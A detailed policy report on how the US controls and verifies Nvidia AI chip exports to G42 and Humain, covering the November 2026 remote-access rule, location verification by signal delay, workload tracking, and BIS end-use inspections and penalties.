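The November 2025 approvals let G42 hold chips itself, and the Microsoft agreement does not automatically cover those chips. G42 had long wanted to go further than that agreement allowed, and its representatives told the CSIS group that it hoped to build 10 to 100 times as much data center capacity, alone or with other partners. At that scale, G42's own administrators would matter far more to the US government than Microsoft's.

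### Chinese equipment and investments

A manufacturer can also gain administrator-like access to a data center if it hides a backdoor in the equipment it sells. This is one reason American officials wanted Huawei out of G42's buildings. According to Semafor, G42 built its data centers from the ground up with only Western hardware to rule out a Chinese backdoor.

G42 did have Chinese equipment to remove. One of its representatives told the CSIS group that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Another admitted that much of it had already lost a good part of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's facilities and seen workers remove and discard Huawei equipment. This is better evidence than G42's word alone, although Microsoft was an investor in G42 or about to become one.

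A senior G42 representative said that in November 2023 the company had also given up its stakes in the Chinese companies ByteDance, xFusion and Honor. In February 2024 its $10 billion investment arm, 42X Fund, told the *Financial Times* that it had divested all its holdings in China.

CSIS gives several reasons for doubt. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chairman, also oversees Lunate, so the holdings remained under his supervision. China did not publicly complain about the removal of its equipment, although it had retaliated against other countries for similar steps. CSIS suggests that the two governments may have reached a quiet understanding but offers no direct evidence of one.

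CSIS was also concerned that G42's promises did not bind the rest of the Emirati technology industry. In February 2024, the state-owned telecoms company e& signed a memorandum with Huawei that covers energy-efficient networks and mentions data centers. In 2021, e& owned 40 percent of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest. CSIS could not tell from public statements whether Huawei's work would affect any American-operated site. One senior Emirati official told CSIS that the UAE had to decouple from China in "that isolated part of our economy" that works with sensitive American technology. On that view, G42 can keep its promises while other Emirati companies, including its business partners, keep buying from Huawei.

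Humain started without G42's history, and its known commitment is simpler. In October 2025, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

That promise is clear and fairly easy to test, since an inspector can recognize a Huawei switch. But it does not exclude equipment from other Chinese companies or restrict who may work in Humain's data centers or rent its chips. The other guarantees Amin gave American officials may cover those subjects. The officials can judge those guarantees, but the public has only his description of them.

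### Screening and watching customers

Customer controls have to keep out military users, companies under sanctions and anyone else the licence excludes. A forbidden user can avoid applying under its own name by setting up a shell company or renting from a legitimate customer that resells its capacity. G42's planned customers include large cloud companies, which have many customers of their own, so checking only the name on G42's contract would miss most of the chips' end users.

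Semafor reports that G42 screens its customers and monitors their computing jobs. Its data centers continuously collect measurements from the machines, and G42 checks them for anomalies in real time. One warning sign is a change in computing load that might mean a customer is building an AI model large enough to raise national security concerns. Training a large model typically keeps many chips busy together for weeks, while the load from answering users' questions tends to rise and fall with demand.

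Telemetry can therefore help G42 catch a customer who rents chips for a small project and then starts a very large one. It is much less useful for showing who benefits from the work, since a training run for a Chinese laboratory can look the same as one for a French laboratory. A customer could also split its work among several accounts or data center companies so that no single operator sees an unusual load. G42 would also have a commercial reason to accept an innocent explanation, because it would be monitoring its own customers.

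### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

Until November 2026, US export rules restricted buying a chip much more tightly than renting one. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China also covers their foreign subsidiaries. The Abu Dhabi office of a Chinese company therefore could not receive a GB300 without a licence, but under the general rules it could rent one from a nearby data center.

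The difference came from the definition of an export. Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS has long treated shipping hardware abroad as an export, as well as transferring software abroad or making it available for download there. Its 2009 opinion on cloud computing, reaffirmed in 2014, fits that definition because the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results of a calculation. BIS reasoned similarly that a foreigner could remotely use software on American servers without an export taking place, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

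This made sense when the government wanted to protect the item itself. With AI, the result of the calculation can be the valuable part, because the customer keeps the trained model when the rental ends. The May 2025 policy statement covered this gap only for training that the supplier knew would serve weapons or military intelligence.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, exactly a year after Commerce announced the Gulf approvals. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, and BIS will accept comments on this one until 19 January 2027. Unusually, officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

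The text that BIS issued controls the purpose for which a data center uses its chips, without declaring that renting is an export. A supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data center will provide computing power above the threshold to companies headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country such as China, or to their foreign subsidiaries. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by refusing to ask.

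Fewer than 570 GB300s would reach the threshold of 12 million units, because each is more powerful than any chip under the H200 rule. That is less than 2 percent of the allowance Commerce gave each Gulf company.

An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings that work as one system. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work and copy data among themselves. A Chinese company could apparently still rent an amount below the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. It is less clear how an operator should count several small Chinese customers at one site, because BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies".

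The rule also requires a data center's owner or operator to get a licence if the data center begins large-scale service to a Chinese company after the chips arrive, even if the owner or operator had no part in the original export. BIS can require this because its rules on in-country transfers cover a change in an item's use. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement. The EAR often exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption is not available here.

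Operators that were providing such service before the rule was published have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legality of these older arrangements are contestable, so operators may challenge them.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the requirement is not a ban. The exempt recommender systems include software that chooses products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS does not consider these systems the same threat to national security.

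### What the rule means for Gulf customers

The remote access rule almost certainly applies to both companies. Humain has no published exemption. G42 no longer needed a licence to receive advanced chips after July 2026, but the Federal Register text of that change keeps the controls on end uses and end users in Part 744 of the EAR. The law firm Steptoe also notes this limit in *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. BIS put the remote access control in Part 744, so it should still apply to G42. This conclusion comes from reading the two rules together, not from a BIS statement about G42.

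For most G42 and Humain customers, the main change will be more questions about who owns them. BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country. Nvidia has to ask G42 and Humain about their customers before it ships more chips, and the two companies have to ask those customers. A new customer in Riyadh may have to show who owns it before it can rent a large cluster.

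The table applies the rule to some possible customers. It leaves out any stricter terms in the licences. It also leaves out the older control on weapons and military intelligence, which can apply to rentals of any size.

| Possible customer of G42 or Humain | Licence needed under the remote access rule? |
|---|---|
| An Emirati hospital group or Saudi energy company with no Chinese parent | No |
| A Chinese company renting less than the threshold | No |
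| A Chinese company renting more than the threshold to train or run AI models | Yes |
| The Abu Dhabi subsidiary of a Chinese company, renting more than the threshold | Yes |
| An American cloud company that passes on more than the threshold to a Chinese company | Yes, because indirect access counts |
| A Chinese online retailer running a commercial recommender system | No |

The new rule in the third row is stricter than the VEU criteria because it covers running finished models as well as training them, but it is looser in that it does not consider how a Chinese company uses an amount below the threshold. A few hundred GB300s are too few to train the largest models quickly, but enough for a good deal of research or for running a model the company trained elsewhere.

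The location of a company's headquarters can also be a misleading test. A company partly owned by Chinese investors, but with its headquarters and ultimate parent in Singapore, does not clearly need a licence under this part of the rule. G42 or Humain would have to discover the Chinese ownership during its checks and then decide whether the company was really based in Singapore.

The Emirati and Saudi governments have their own reasons to care about these decisions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. BIS also lists downgrading a country's export status as a possible consequence. The UAE gained a better status only in July 2026, so if one Abu Dhabi data center screens customers carelessly, the whole country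 could lose more than the data center would by turning a customer away.

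## How the location and use of the chips are reported

BIS will learn how carefully G42 and Humain screen their customers mainly from what the companies report. A report can cover how many chips a company holds, where they are, and who runs what on them. Knowing where the chips are does not establish who is using them, since a customer that the licence forbids could be using chips that are all in the right building in Abu Dhabi.

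The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists facts about AI that one party can verify for another today or in the near future. These facts include the amount of computing hardware, its location, and how much of it an operator uses for training or for inference. The board adds that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

### From the purchase to the report

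*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the records created when a chip is sold to the Gulf. The licence application gives the quantity and the end user. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details in the Automated Export System, a federal database that BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read but the public cannot. The database covers exports from the United States, so servers shipped to the Gulf directly from a factory in another country might not appear in it.

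When the chips ship, the carrier produces tracking data and an air waybill or bill of lading, and the receiving warehouse records what arrived. BIS can compare these records with the licence to check that the approved, shipped and delivered quantities match. The check is easier when the buyer deals directly with Nvidia or a server builder such as Dell than when the chips pass through distributors and resellers.

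Records of the chips are weakest after delivery. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence and export records show how much a company has received over time, but an inspector needs to know what is in the building now. The EAR's general record-keeping rule does not require inventory logs, although the VEU programme required them, along with reports twice a year. If BIS wanted G42 and Humain to keep a current list of chips by serial number, it probably had to write that requirement into their licences.

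Even an honest operator's chip count changes as faulty chips are replaced. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research center, staff replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 older Nvidia chips per year. At the same rate, a company with 35,000 chips would replace almost 160 a year. Replaced chips can legitimately leave the building, so a useful report has to track broken chips as well as working ones. Serial numbers on labels can also be forged, so a stronger check is to switch on a sample of chips and verify each one's identity electronically.

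For the Gulf sales, little of this trail is public.

| Record | What it can show | What is public about G42 and Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Approved buyer and quantity | Both buyers and their equal ceilings |
| US export filing | What left the United States, and for whom | Nothing, because the filings are confidential |
| Shipping and warehouse records | Quantities shipped and received | First deliveries to Humain and to the UAE, without quantities |
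| Inventory by serial number | Chips on site now | G42's plan for a system that would verify location |
| Report to BIS | Whatever the licence requires | That Commerce set reporting requirements, but not what they are |

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The reliability of an inventory that lists a chip in Abu Dhabi depends on the company that wrote it. Location verification lets an outsider check the claim. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

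Suppose that a landmark in Abu Dhabi receives a valid reply after 2 milliseconds. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal had to go out and come back:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × 2 ms ÷ 2 = 200 km

The chip is therefore within about 200 kilometres of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs some of the time to sign its reply. The calculation assumes fibre, but a radio signal travels through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a verifier who suspected a radio link would have to allow for 300 kilometres.

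The measurement rules out China, the nearest part of which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, because a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. It does not prove that the chip is in the UAE, let alone in G42's building, because a circle with a radius of 200 kilometres around Abu Dhabi reaches into Oman. A second landmark narrows the area. If one in Dubai received a reply in 1 millisecond, the chip would also have to be within 100 kilometres of Dubai.

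The signed reply and its delay do not help identify the chip's user. The chip returns the same reply in the same 2 milliseconds whether it is idle, rented to an Emirati hospital, or rented to a company in China. The landmark would measure a longer delay if the chip itself were shipped to China.

#### Accuracy

Real networks add delays unrelated to distance. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a paper on internet security, notes that indirect routes and congestion weaken the correlation between delay and distance, but that it remains strong. It cites a method that had located machines to within a few hundred metres. For AI chips, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says the result would typically be accurate only to the level of a country, though a landmark very close to the chip could make it much more accurate.

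How accurately BIS needs to locate chips depends on what it wants to rule out. Country-level accuracy is enough to detect a chip that has gone from Abu Dhabi to China, but would miss a transfer from G42 to another company in the same city, which can also need a licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that sites near the border of a restricted country also need unusual accuracy. It suggests combining several landmarks with past measurements to find the most likely location.

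The method is cheap for a chip maker. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. But it works only once a chip is installed and connected. If someone stole chips from a warehouse, the method would not reveal the theft until BIS noticed that the chips had never come online.

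#### Ways to cheat

An operator can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but making it look closer is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could use private high-speed cables to do this. This would fool a verifier who assumes ordinary internet speeds, but not one who uses the speed of light as the limit. An attacker who took over a landmark could also falsify the measurements.

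The more serious weakness is that a chip's identity could be faked. If someone copied the secret key out of a chip, a decoy in Abu Dhabi could respond in its place while the real chip was used somewhere else. Tee and Happel (2026) write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia's security features are not designed to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. They suggest that an attacker could extract the keys with laboratory tools such as focused ion beams. This takes skill and expensive equipment, but the owner of a data center has the necessary physical access.

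Tee and Happel propose recognizing chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of stored keys. Their program makes the parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. Before a sale, the manufacturer would record each chip's results for many secret starting numbers. The verifier would later send the chip one of those numbers and compare its result with the recorded one, using each number only once so that nobody could replay an old result.

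The researchers tested the program on 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. The result is promising, but the sample was small, as G42 and Humain may each have more than a thousand times as many chips. The researchers have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, move or change temperature.

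The program's running time also makes distance hard to measure. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the signal's journey. If a cheat ran the program 1 percent faster, it would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 2,900 kilometres, which is more than the distance from Abu Dhabi to western China. A verifier could use the fingerprint to confirm the chip's identity and a separate, faster message to measure distance, but would then need to be sure that the same chip had answered both.

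### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has already built part of the technology needed for location verification. In December 2025, while bills that would require location checks were before Congress, the company announced software that lets data center operators monitor their chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the software as a response to pressure from American policymakers and reports that the location feature was expected first on the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia confirmed that it was working on a method that uses communication delays between chips and its own servers.

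In its own announcement, Nvidia emphasizes maintenance and describes the software as an optional service that customers install themselves and that cannot change how the chips work. It also says its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, "kill switches" or backdoors. Nvidia had a commercial reason to stress this, because China's cybersecurity agency had already questioned it about possible backdoors.

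Nvidia has since released the service to customers in general, for free, under the name Fleet Intelligence. A small program on each server sends measurements to an online dashboard, and Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can see what it collects. On Blackwell chips, the service also checks their integrity every day or on request. The chip signs a description of its configuration, and Nvidia's servers compare it with the expected values. This can show that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware.

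Evidence of location is weaker. The dashboard groups machines by "compute zone", a set of machines that the customer has enrolled at the same site. Nvidia's description of the general release does not mention delay measurements, so the location shown may be only what the customer entered. The service collects data about the machines but not about the people who rent them.

G42 or Humain could download reports from Fleet Intelligence and send them to BIS, which would be better evidence than a spreadsheet. It is unclear whether either company does so. G42's reports would be incomplete, because the service covers only Nvidia chips and G42 also expects chips from AMD and Cerebras.

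### G42's common operating picture

G42 has proposed a single system that would cover both the location and the use of the chips. On 23 February 2026 it announced its "intent to develop and implement" an assurance framework for American chips in its data centers. The framework's name refers to computing within Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative on the security of technology supply chains, which the UAE had joined in January. The framework centers on the common operating picture.

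According to G42, the system is designed to verify where the regulated chips are and who physically controls them. It would provide continuous information about their deployment and authorized use, include safeguards that match US export controls, and create "structured engagement channels" with regulators. G42 also intends to use cryptography to track computing work across its regulated clusters.

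The plan could give BIS far more information than a report twice a year, but G42 leaves the most important arrangements unspecified in its announcement. The channel to regulators could be a live display in Washington, a monthly file, or a phone number for questions. G42 also does not specify whether BIS would see the raw logs or only G42's summary of them. The plan is limited to chips in G42's own environment, so it may not cover machines that Microsoft operates in the UAE.

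#### A plan, a pilot or a working system

In November 2025, G42 described a common operating picture as already existing, but three months later it announced that it intended to build one. In November, the phrase may have meant a shared understanding of the rules rather than software.

Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for economic affairs, discussed the plan the day after G42 announced it, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing *Advancing National Security Through Commercial Diplomacy* (2026). He said the announcement "sets a pilot for a potential model on a voluntary basis", according to Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. G42 had "agreed to build" a system that "could allow" American policymakers to be sure that nobody was misusing its clusters. Citizen Portal's *State Department Witness Says New "Paxilica" Coalition Will Secure AI Supply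 Chains* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the hearing, quotes Helberg as adding that the framework could spread to other Pax Silica countries "if successful".

*The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, a promotional page from the UAE Embassy in Washington that dates from July 2026 or later, makes the system sound more advanced. It describes G42 as "piloting" a system that "gives" American partners a real-time view of the chips, and it uses the present tense for the tracking of "every 'token' and workload". It does not say how many chips the pilot covers, which American agency uses the system, or what that agency has found.

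In another passage from the hearing, which the UAE Embassy reproduces, Helberg described a platform that "uses" cryptography to track every token. G42 had announced only the day before that it intended to build this, so his use of the present tense is weak evidence that anything was running.

By late 2026 G42 was probably piloting the framework on an unknown number of chips. Avellar and Grunewald, whose paper came out in August and September 2026, still call it "under development", which is consistent with the embassy's word, "piloting". A pilot on a few racks could do everything the embassy describes and still leave most of the 35,000 chips uncovered.

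Helberg called the common operating picture "voluntary". If so, G42 could presumably delay or abandon it without breaching its licence. G42 could still use it to meet Commerce's compulsory reporting requirements, and BIS could later make it compulsory. Helberg works for the State Department, while BIS writes the licences, so his remark does not settle whether BIS had already asked for something similar.

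#### Humain

Commerce applied its reporting requirements to both companies, so Humain must also give BIS some account of its chips. The form of this reporting is unknown, as is whether Humain has or plans a system like G42's. Avellar and Grunewald mention only G42's framework, but they were surveying verification methods and had no need to list every company's plans.

Humain could manage without its own reporting system by sending BIS ordinary inventories, using Nvidia's software at the AI factories it runs, and relying on Amazon's records in Riyadh. G42 offers its framework as a model for others, but first of all for Pax Silica countries, and Saudi Arabia is not among the partners that Citizen Portal lists from Helberg's testimony.

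### What tracking a workload could prove

G42 promises tracking at the level of the "token". The announcement doesn't define the term, but in AI a token is a small unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. A data center that runs a chatbot can count tokens for each customer, but a scientific simulation may not use any.

The simplest cryptographic safeguard is a log in which each entry contains a mathematical digest of the one before. If an administrator later deletes the record of a customer's job, the digests no longer match and a reader can detect the change. This protects an entry only after it is written, so it would not reveal a false name that the administrator entered at the start.

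A chip can provide better evidence by signing a statement about the software it is running. The American company EQTYLab sells broadly similar software for Nvidia and Intel chips. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison, 2025) describes how this software produces tamper-proof certificates for AI processes. Such a certificate could show that a particular program ran on a genuine chip with approved settings. G42 has not named the technology it plans to use, and its system may work differently.

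The certificate would still not show what the program is for. The same training code can produce a model for a hospital or an army, depending on the data. To judge the purpose, BIS would have to see the data and the code, or trust someone who had. Customers would resist that, and the UAE also worries about foreign access to data.

Confidential computing, a hardware feature that shields a program and its data while they are in use, offers a partial solution. The UN Scientific Advisory Board explains that two parties could agree on checking software, run it on private material, and learn only the result. BIS might use this to learn that a job was below a certain size without seeing the customer's model. The board warns that the protection is unlikely to withstand every attack by a state. This is relevant in Abu Dhabi because the UAE's national security adviser chairs the company that holds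 the machines.

A customer can sign each job with its own cryptographic key to prove which account sent the job, but identifying who is behind the account still depends on G42's customer checks.

#### Checking that nothing is missing

The operator also has to put all of its work through the tracking system, because even perfect records of most jobs would not reveal forbidden ones that went unrecorded. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the logs with the capacity of the hardware.

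A company with 35,000 chips has 25.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logs and bills account for 20 million, the remaining 5.2 million should be idle time, repairs or the company's own work. That gap could hide more than 7,000 chips working all month, so an auditor would want evidence that those chips were idle.

Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that apply the same idea to each customer. The operator would multiply the number of chips a customer used by their top speed, the share of that speed the customer achieved, and their running time. This gives the total number of calculations, which indicates how large a model the customer could have trained. The auditor would compare that total with billing records and, where possible, with power use. Avellar and Grunewald add that operators would probably need to share information with one another, because a customer can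 divide its work among several data centers.

The remote access rule of November 2026 sets its threshold in units of computing power, which is a rate, so total calculations are the wrong measure for it. The records also have to show how many chips a Chinese customer could use at the same time. A customer that rents 1,000 GB300s for a day may cross the threshold, while one that rents 100 for a year may not, even though the second does far more computing in total.

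Electricity meters could be used to check chip use without relying on the operator's logs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests adding meters that detect tampering and send signed readings to the verifier. If thousands of supposedly idle chips drew full power, BIS would have reason to ask questions, although the meters could not show which program was running or for which customer.

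## Inspections and penalties for a breach

If a company's inventory contained discrepancies, or its power use did not match its logs, BIS would have a reason to inspect. It usually does this through an end-use check, in which US officials visit or make inquiries to confirm that an exported item is at the location and put to the use stated in the licence. Neither Commerce nor the companies have announced such a check at a G42 or Humain data center.

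### From selection to finding

BIS makes most of its end-use checks after shipment, and only these could reveal misuse of the Gulf chips. It makes a few before it decides on a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the process in its review of checks related to Russia and Belarus.

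A specialist selects a shipment or buyer from shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports, then tries to get the paperwork from the exporter, including the licence with all its conditions. An inspector who visited G42 or Humain could therefore know licence terms that are not public.

Next, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, a BIS agent posted to an American embassy or consulate, usually arranges the visit with the host government. The officer has no police powers abroad and cannot enter without consent.

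BIS set a deadline for that consent in October 2022. Kurland (2024), testifying for BIS, told the Senate that a foreign government had 60 days to enable a check. After that, BIS could put the unchecked company on its Unverified List, which it uses to tell exporters that it could not confirm a company's legitimacy. In 2023, BIS listed 31 parties in China for failing to schedule checks in time. This policy dates from the Biden administration, and BIS may now handle delays differently.

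At the site, the officer verifies that the items are there and that the company is using them as intended. The officer then writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings:

- "favorable", if the company is complying fully;
- "unfavorable", if there are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorized use;
- "unverified", if the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company restricted access.

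A supervisor in the United States decides the final rating. After an unfavorable rating, the specialist should open an investigative lead. Either of the two bad ratings should also put the company on an internal watch list, so that BIS examines later licence applications involving it more closely.

### What an officer could see in a data center

Counting the machines would be fairly quick, because 35,000 GB300s fill only about 486 servers. Checking every serial number would take much longer, but a random sample can reveal a large diversion. Suppose that a company had secretly moved 1,000 of its 35,000 chips and still listed them as present. An officer who picked 100 entries from the list and looked for those chips would have this chance of finding at least one missing:

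1 − (34,000 ÷ 35,000)^100 ≈ 94%

This works only if the officer, not the company, chooses the entries and electronically confirms the identities of some chips instead of trusting the labels.

Misuse of chips that are still in the building is much harder to detect. The officer could inspect the doors, the guards and the make of the network equipment, but would need contracts and usage logs to learn who had rented the chips.

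Advance notice makes this problem worse. A company could pause a forbidden customer's work for the day of the visit and restart it that evening, whereas it could not easily bring 1,000 chips back from China. To detect the forbidden work, an officer would need reliable logs from the months before the visit. The VEU criteria required operators to open their records and facilities to BIS, but it is unknown whether the Gulf licences do.

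### No reported visit to G42 or Humain

No public statement gives BIS a specific right to inspect either company's data centers. Commerce promised only that BIS would monitor compliance. The July 2026 rule that lets G42 receive chips without a licence does not mention a duty to accept inspections, although the Federal Register text notes that BIS has an export control officer in the UAE.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask for a visit even if the licence has no clause providing for one. Its end-use checks also cover goods that did not need an export licence, according to its web page *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*. A clause in the licence would still be useful, because it could oblige the company to agree and make a refusal a violation in itself.

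No BIS visit has been reported, but one may have taken place, since BIS could keep the visit and its result confidential. The known visits to G42's facilities, by Microsoft staff and by the scholars who wrote for CSIS, were not US government inspections.

American officials have inspected at least one other foreign data center company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, said it had cooperated with US inspections, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The US Department of Justice is nevertheless leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations by the company, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

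The Megaspeed case also suggests that factors other than the evidence can affect an investigation. Commerce investigators suspected the company of smuggling Nvidia chips into China, but their work stopped suddenly, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). The halt followed an intervention by Nvidia, according to the headline. In a similar inquiry into G42 or Humain, two governments that the United States counts as partners would also have an interest in the outcome.

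### Officers, money and follow-up

The same Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) post in Dubai would normally inspect both companies. Its officer covers the UAE, Saudi Arabia and 13 other countries, from Malta to Yemen, according to the post's *ECO* page on the BIS website. Export control officers also advise businesses and work with local authorities, so they cannot spend all their time on inspections.

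BIS's website lists eleven officer positions worldwide, one of them in Dubai, plus an analyst in Canada. The list is probably out of date. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, gave a figure of 25 enforcement officials overseas in July 2026 testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). It is unclear whether any of the additional officials work in Dubai.

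The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, before the Gulf approvals, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers carried out about 88 percent of the checks. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each averaged about 135 checks a year, or two to three a week. At that pace, an officer would struggle to spend several days inspecting one large data center.

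The Trump administration has asked Congress for much more money and staff. The total budget figures in the table come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, which also reports that the 40 extra officials abroad would be export control officers. The 2025 enforcement budget comes from testimony by David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS (Peters 2026, in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*).

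| Resource | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | – | $235 million | $450 million | Mondaq |
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million | Peters; Kessler |
| Enforcement positions | – | 299 | 669 | Kessler |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 12 | 25 | 65 | Axios; Kessler |

Kessler told the committee that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He said its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He was asking for money, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But critics of the administration also worry about staffing. Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a July 2026 letter that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). That figure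 covers the whole department, and she asked Kessler how many people had left BIS.

BIS has also neglected checks it had already approved, so more officers would not solve every problem. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. It found that 99 were still open in BIS's system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the audit.

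The audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus found similar gaps. Of 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked supporting documents in BIS's main system. In one case, almost two years passed before a specialist put a company rated "unverified" on the watch list. BIS agreed with most of the recommendations but defended the value of its checks, pointing out that nearly 20 percent of those related to Russia and Belarus had ended in a bad rating.

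Some of these weaknesses matter less in the Gulf. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand to find suspicious sales to Russia, but BIS already knows that the buyers are G42 and Humain and has promised to monitor them. Poor follow-up would matter just as much, since a problem found in Riyadh has no effect until someone in Washington acts on it.

### Whom a licence binds

An export licence usually belongs to the exporter that applied for it. It names the approved items, the authorized end users and any intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Licenses Under the Export Administration Regulations*. Commerce has not disclosed who holds the licences for the Gulf sales. The holder could be Nvidia, a server maker such as Dell, or another seller.

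Under the EAR, the licence holder is responsible for all the conditions except those that BIS directs at another party. The holder must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them, and BIS can also require the holder to get their written acknowledgment. A ban on moving the chips without permission could therefore pass from BIS through the seller to G42 or Humain. The seller could repeat the ban in the sales contract, which would let it sue or stop deliveries if the buyer violated the ban.

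The buyer also has duties, because the EAR apply to a controlled item wherever it goes. If Humain passed its chips to another Saudi company without the required permission, it would violate the rules even if its contract did not mention such transfers. As a precedent, Peters cites a $1.5 million penalty that BIS imposed on Exyte Management for failing to prevent transfers within a country to companies on the Entity List, the US government's main trade blacklist.

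BIS can also fine a foreign company for goods made outside the United States if they are subject to the EAR. In June 2026, BIS announced that the German company Bosch had agreed to pay about $36 million for sending foreign-made sensors and software worth about $72 million to Huawei and its affiliates without the required licence. Bosch had reported the violations itself and cooperated with the investigation.

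If G42 or Humain misused its chips, a seller that knew of the plan, ignored warning signs or failed to pass on the conditions could face penalties. A seller that met its own obligations and had no reason for suspicion would be much harder to punish for what the buyer did later, and BIS would have to act against the buyer.

### Cutting off chips and support

BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without first going to court. This makes revocation its fastest response, but it stops only chips the exporter has not yet shipped. A company that already had all 35,000 chips could keep running them.

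BIS could make those chips harder to maintain. The EAR forbid people from servicing an item if they know it was exported or used in violation of the rules. BIS uses this rule against aircraft that it lists as violating the EAR. Until September 2025, the list included eight aircraft from the Belarusian airline Belavia, and the listing blocked their maintenance and repair. The same rule could stop Nvidia from repairing chips that a Gulf company had diverted. The effect would be slow, however, since perhaps only 160 of a company's 35,000 chips would fail each year.

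Refusing later licences would hurt the companies more, because both want far more chips than the first approvals allow. G42 is exempt from needing a licence for now, so BIS would have to end that exemption before it could refuse one.

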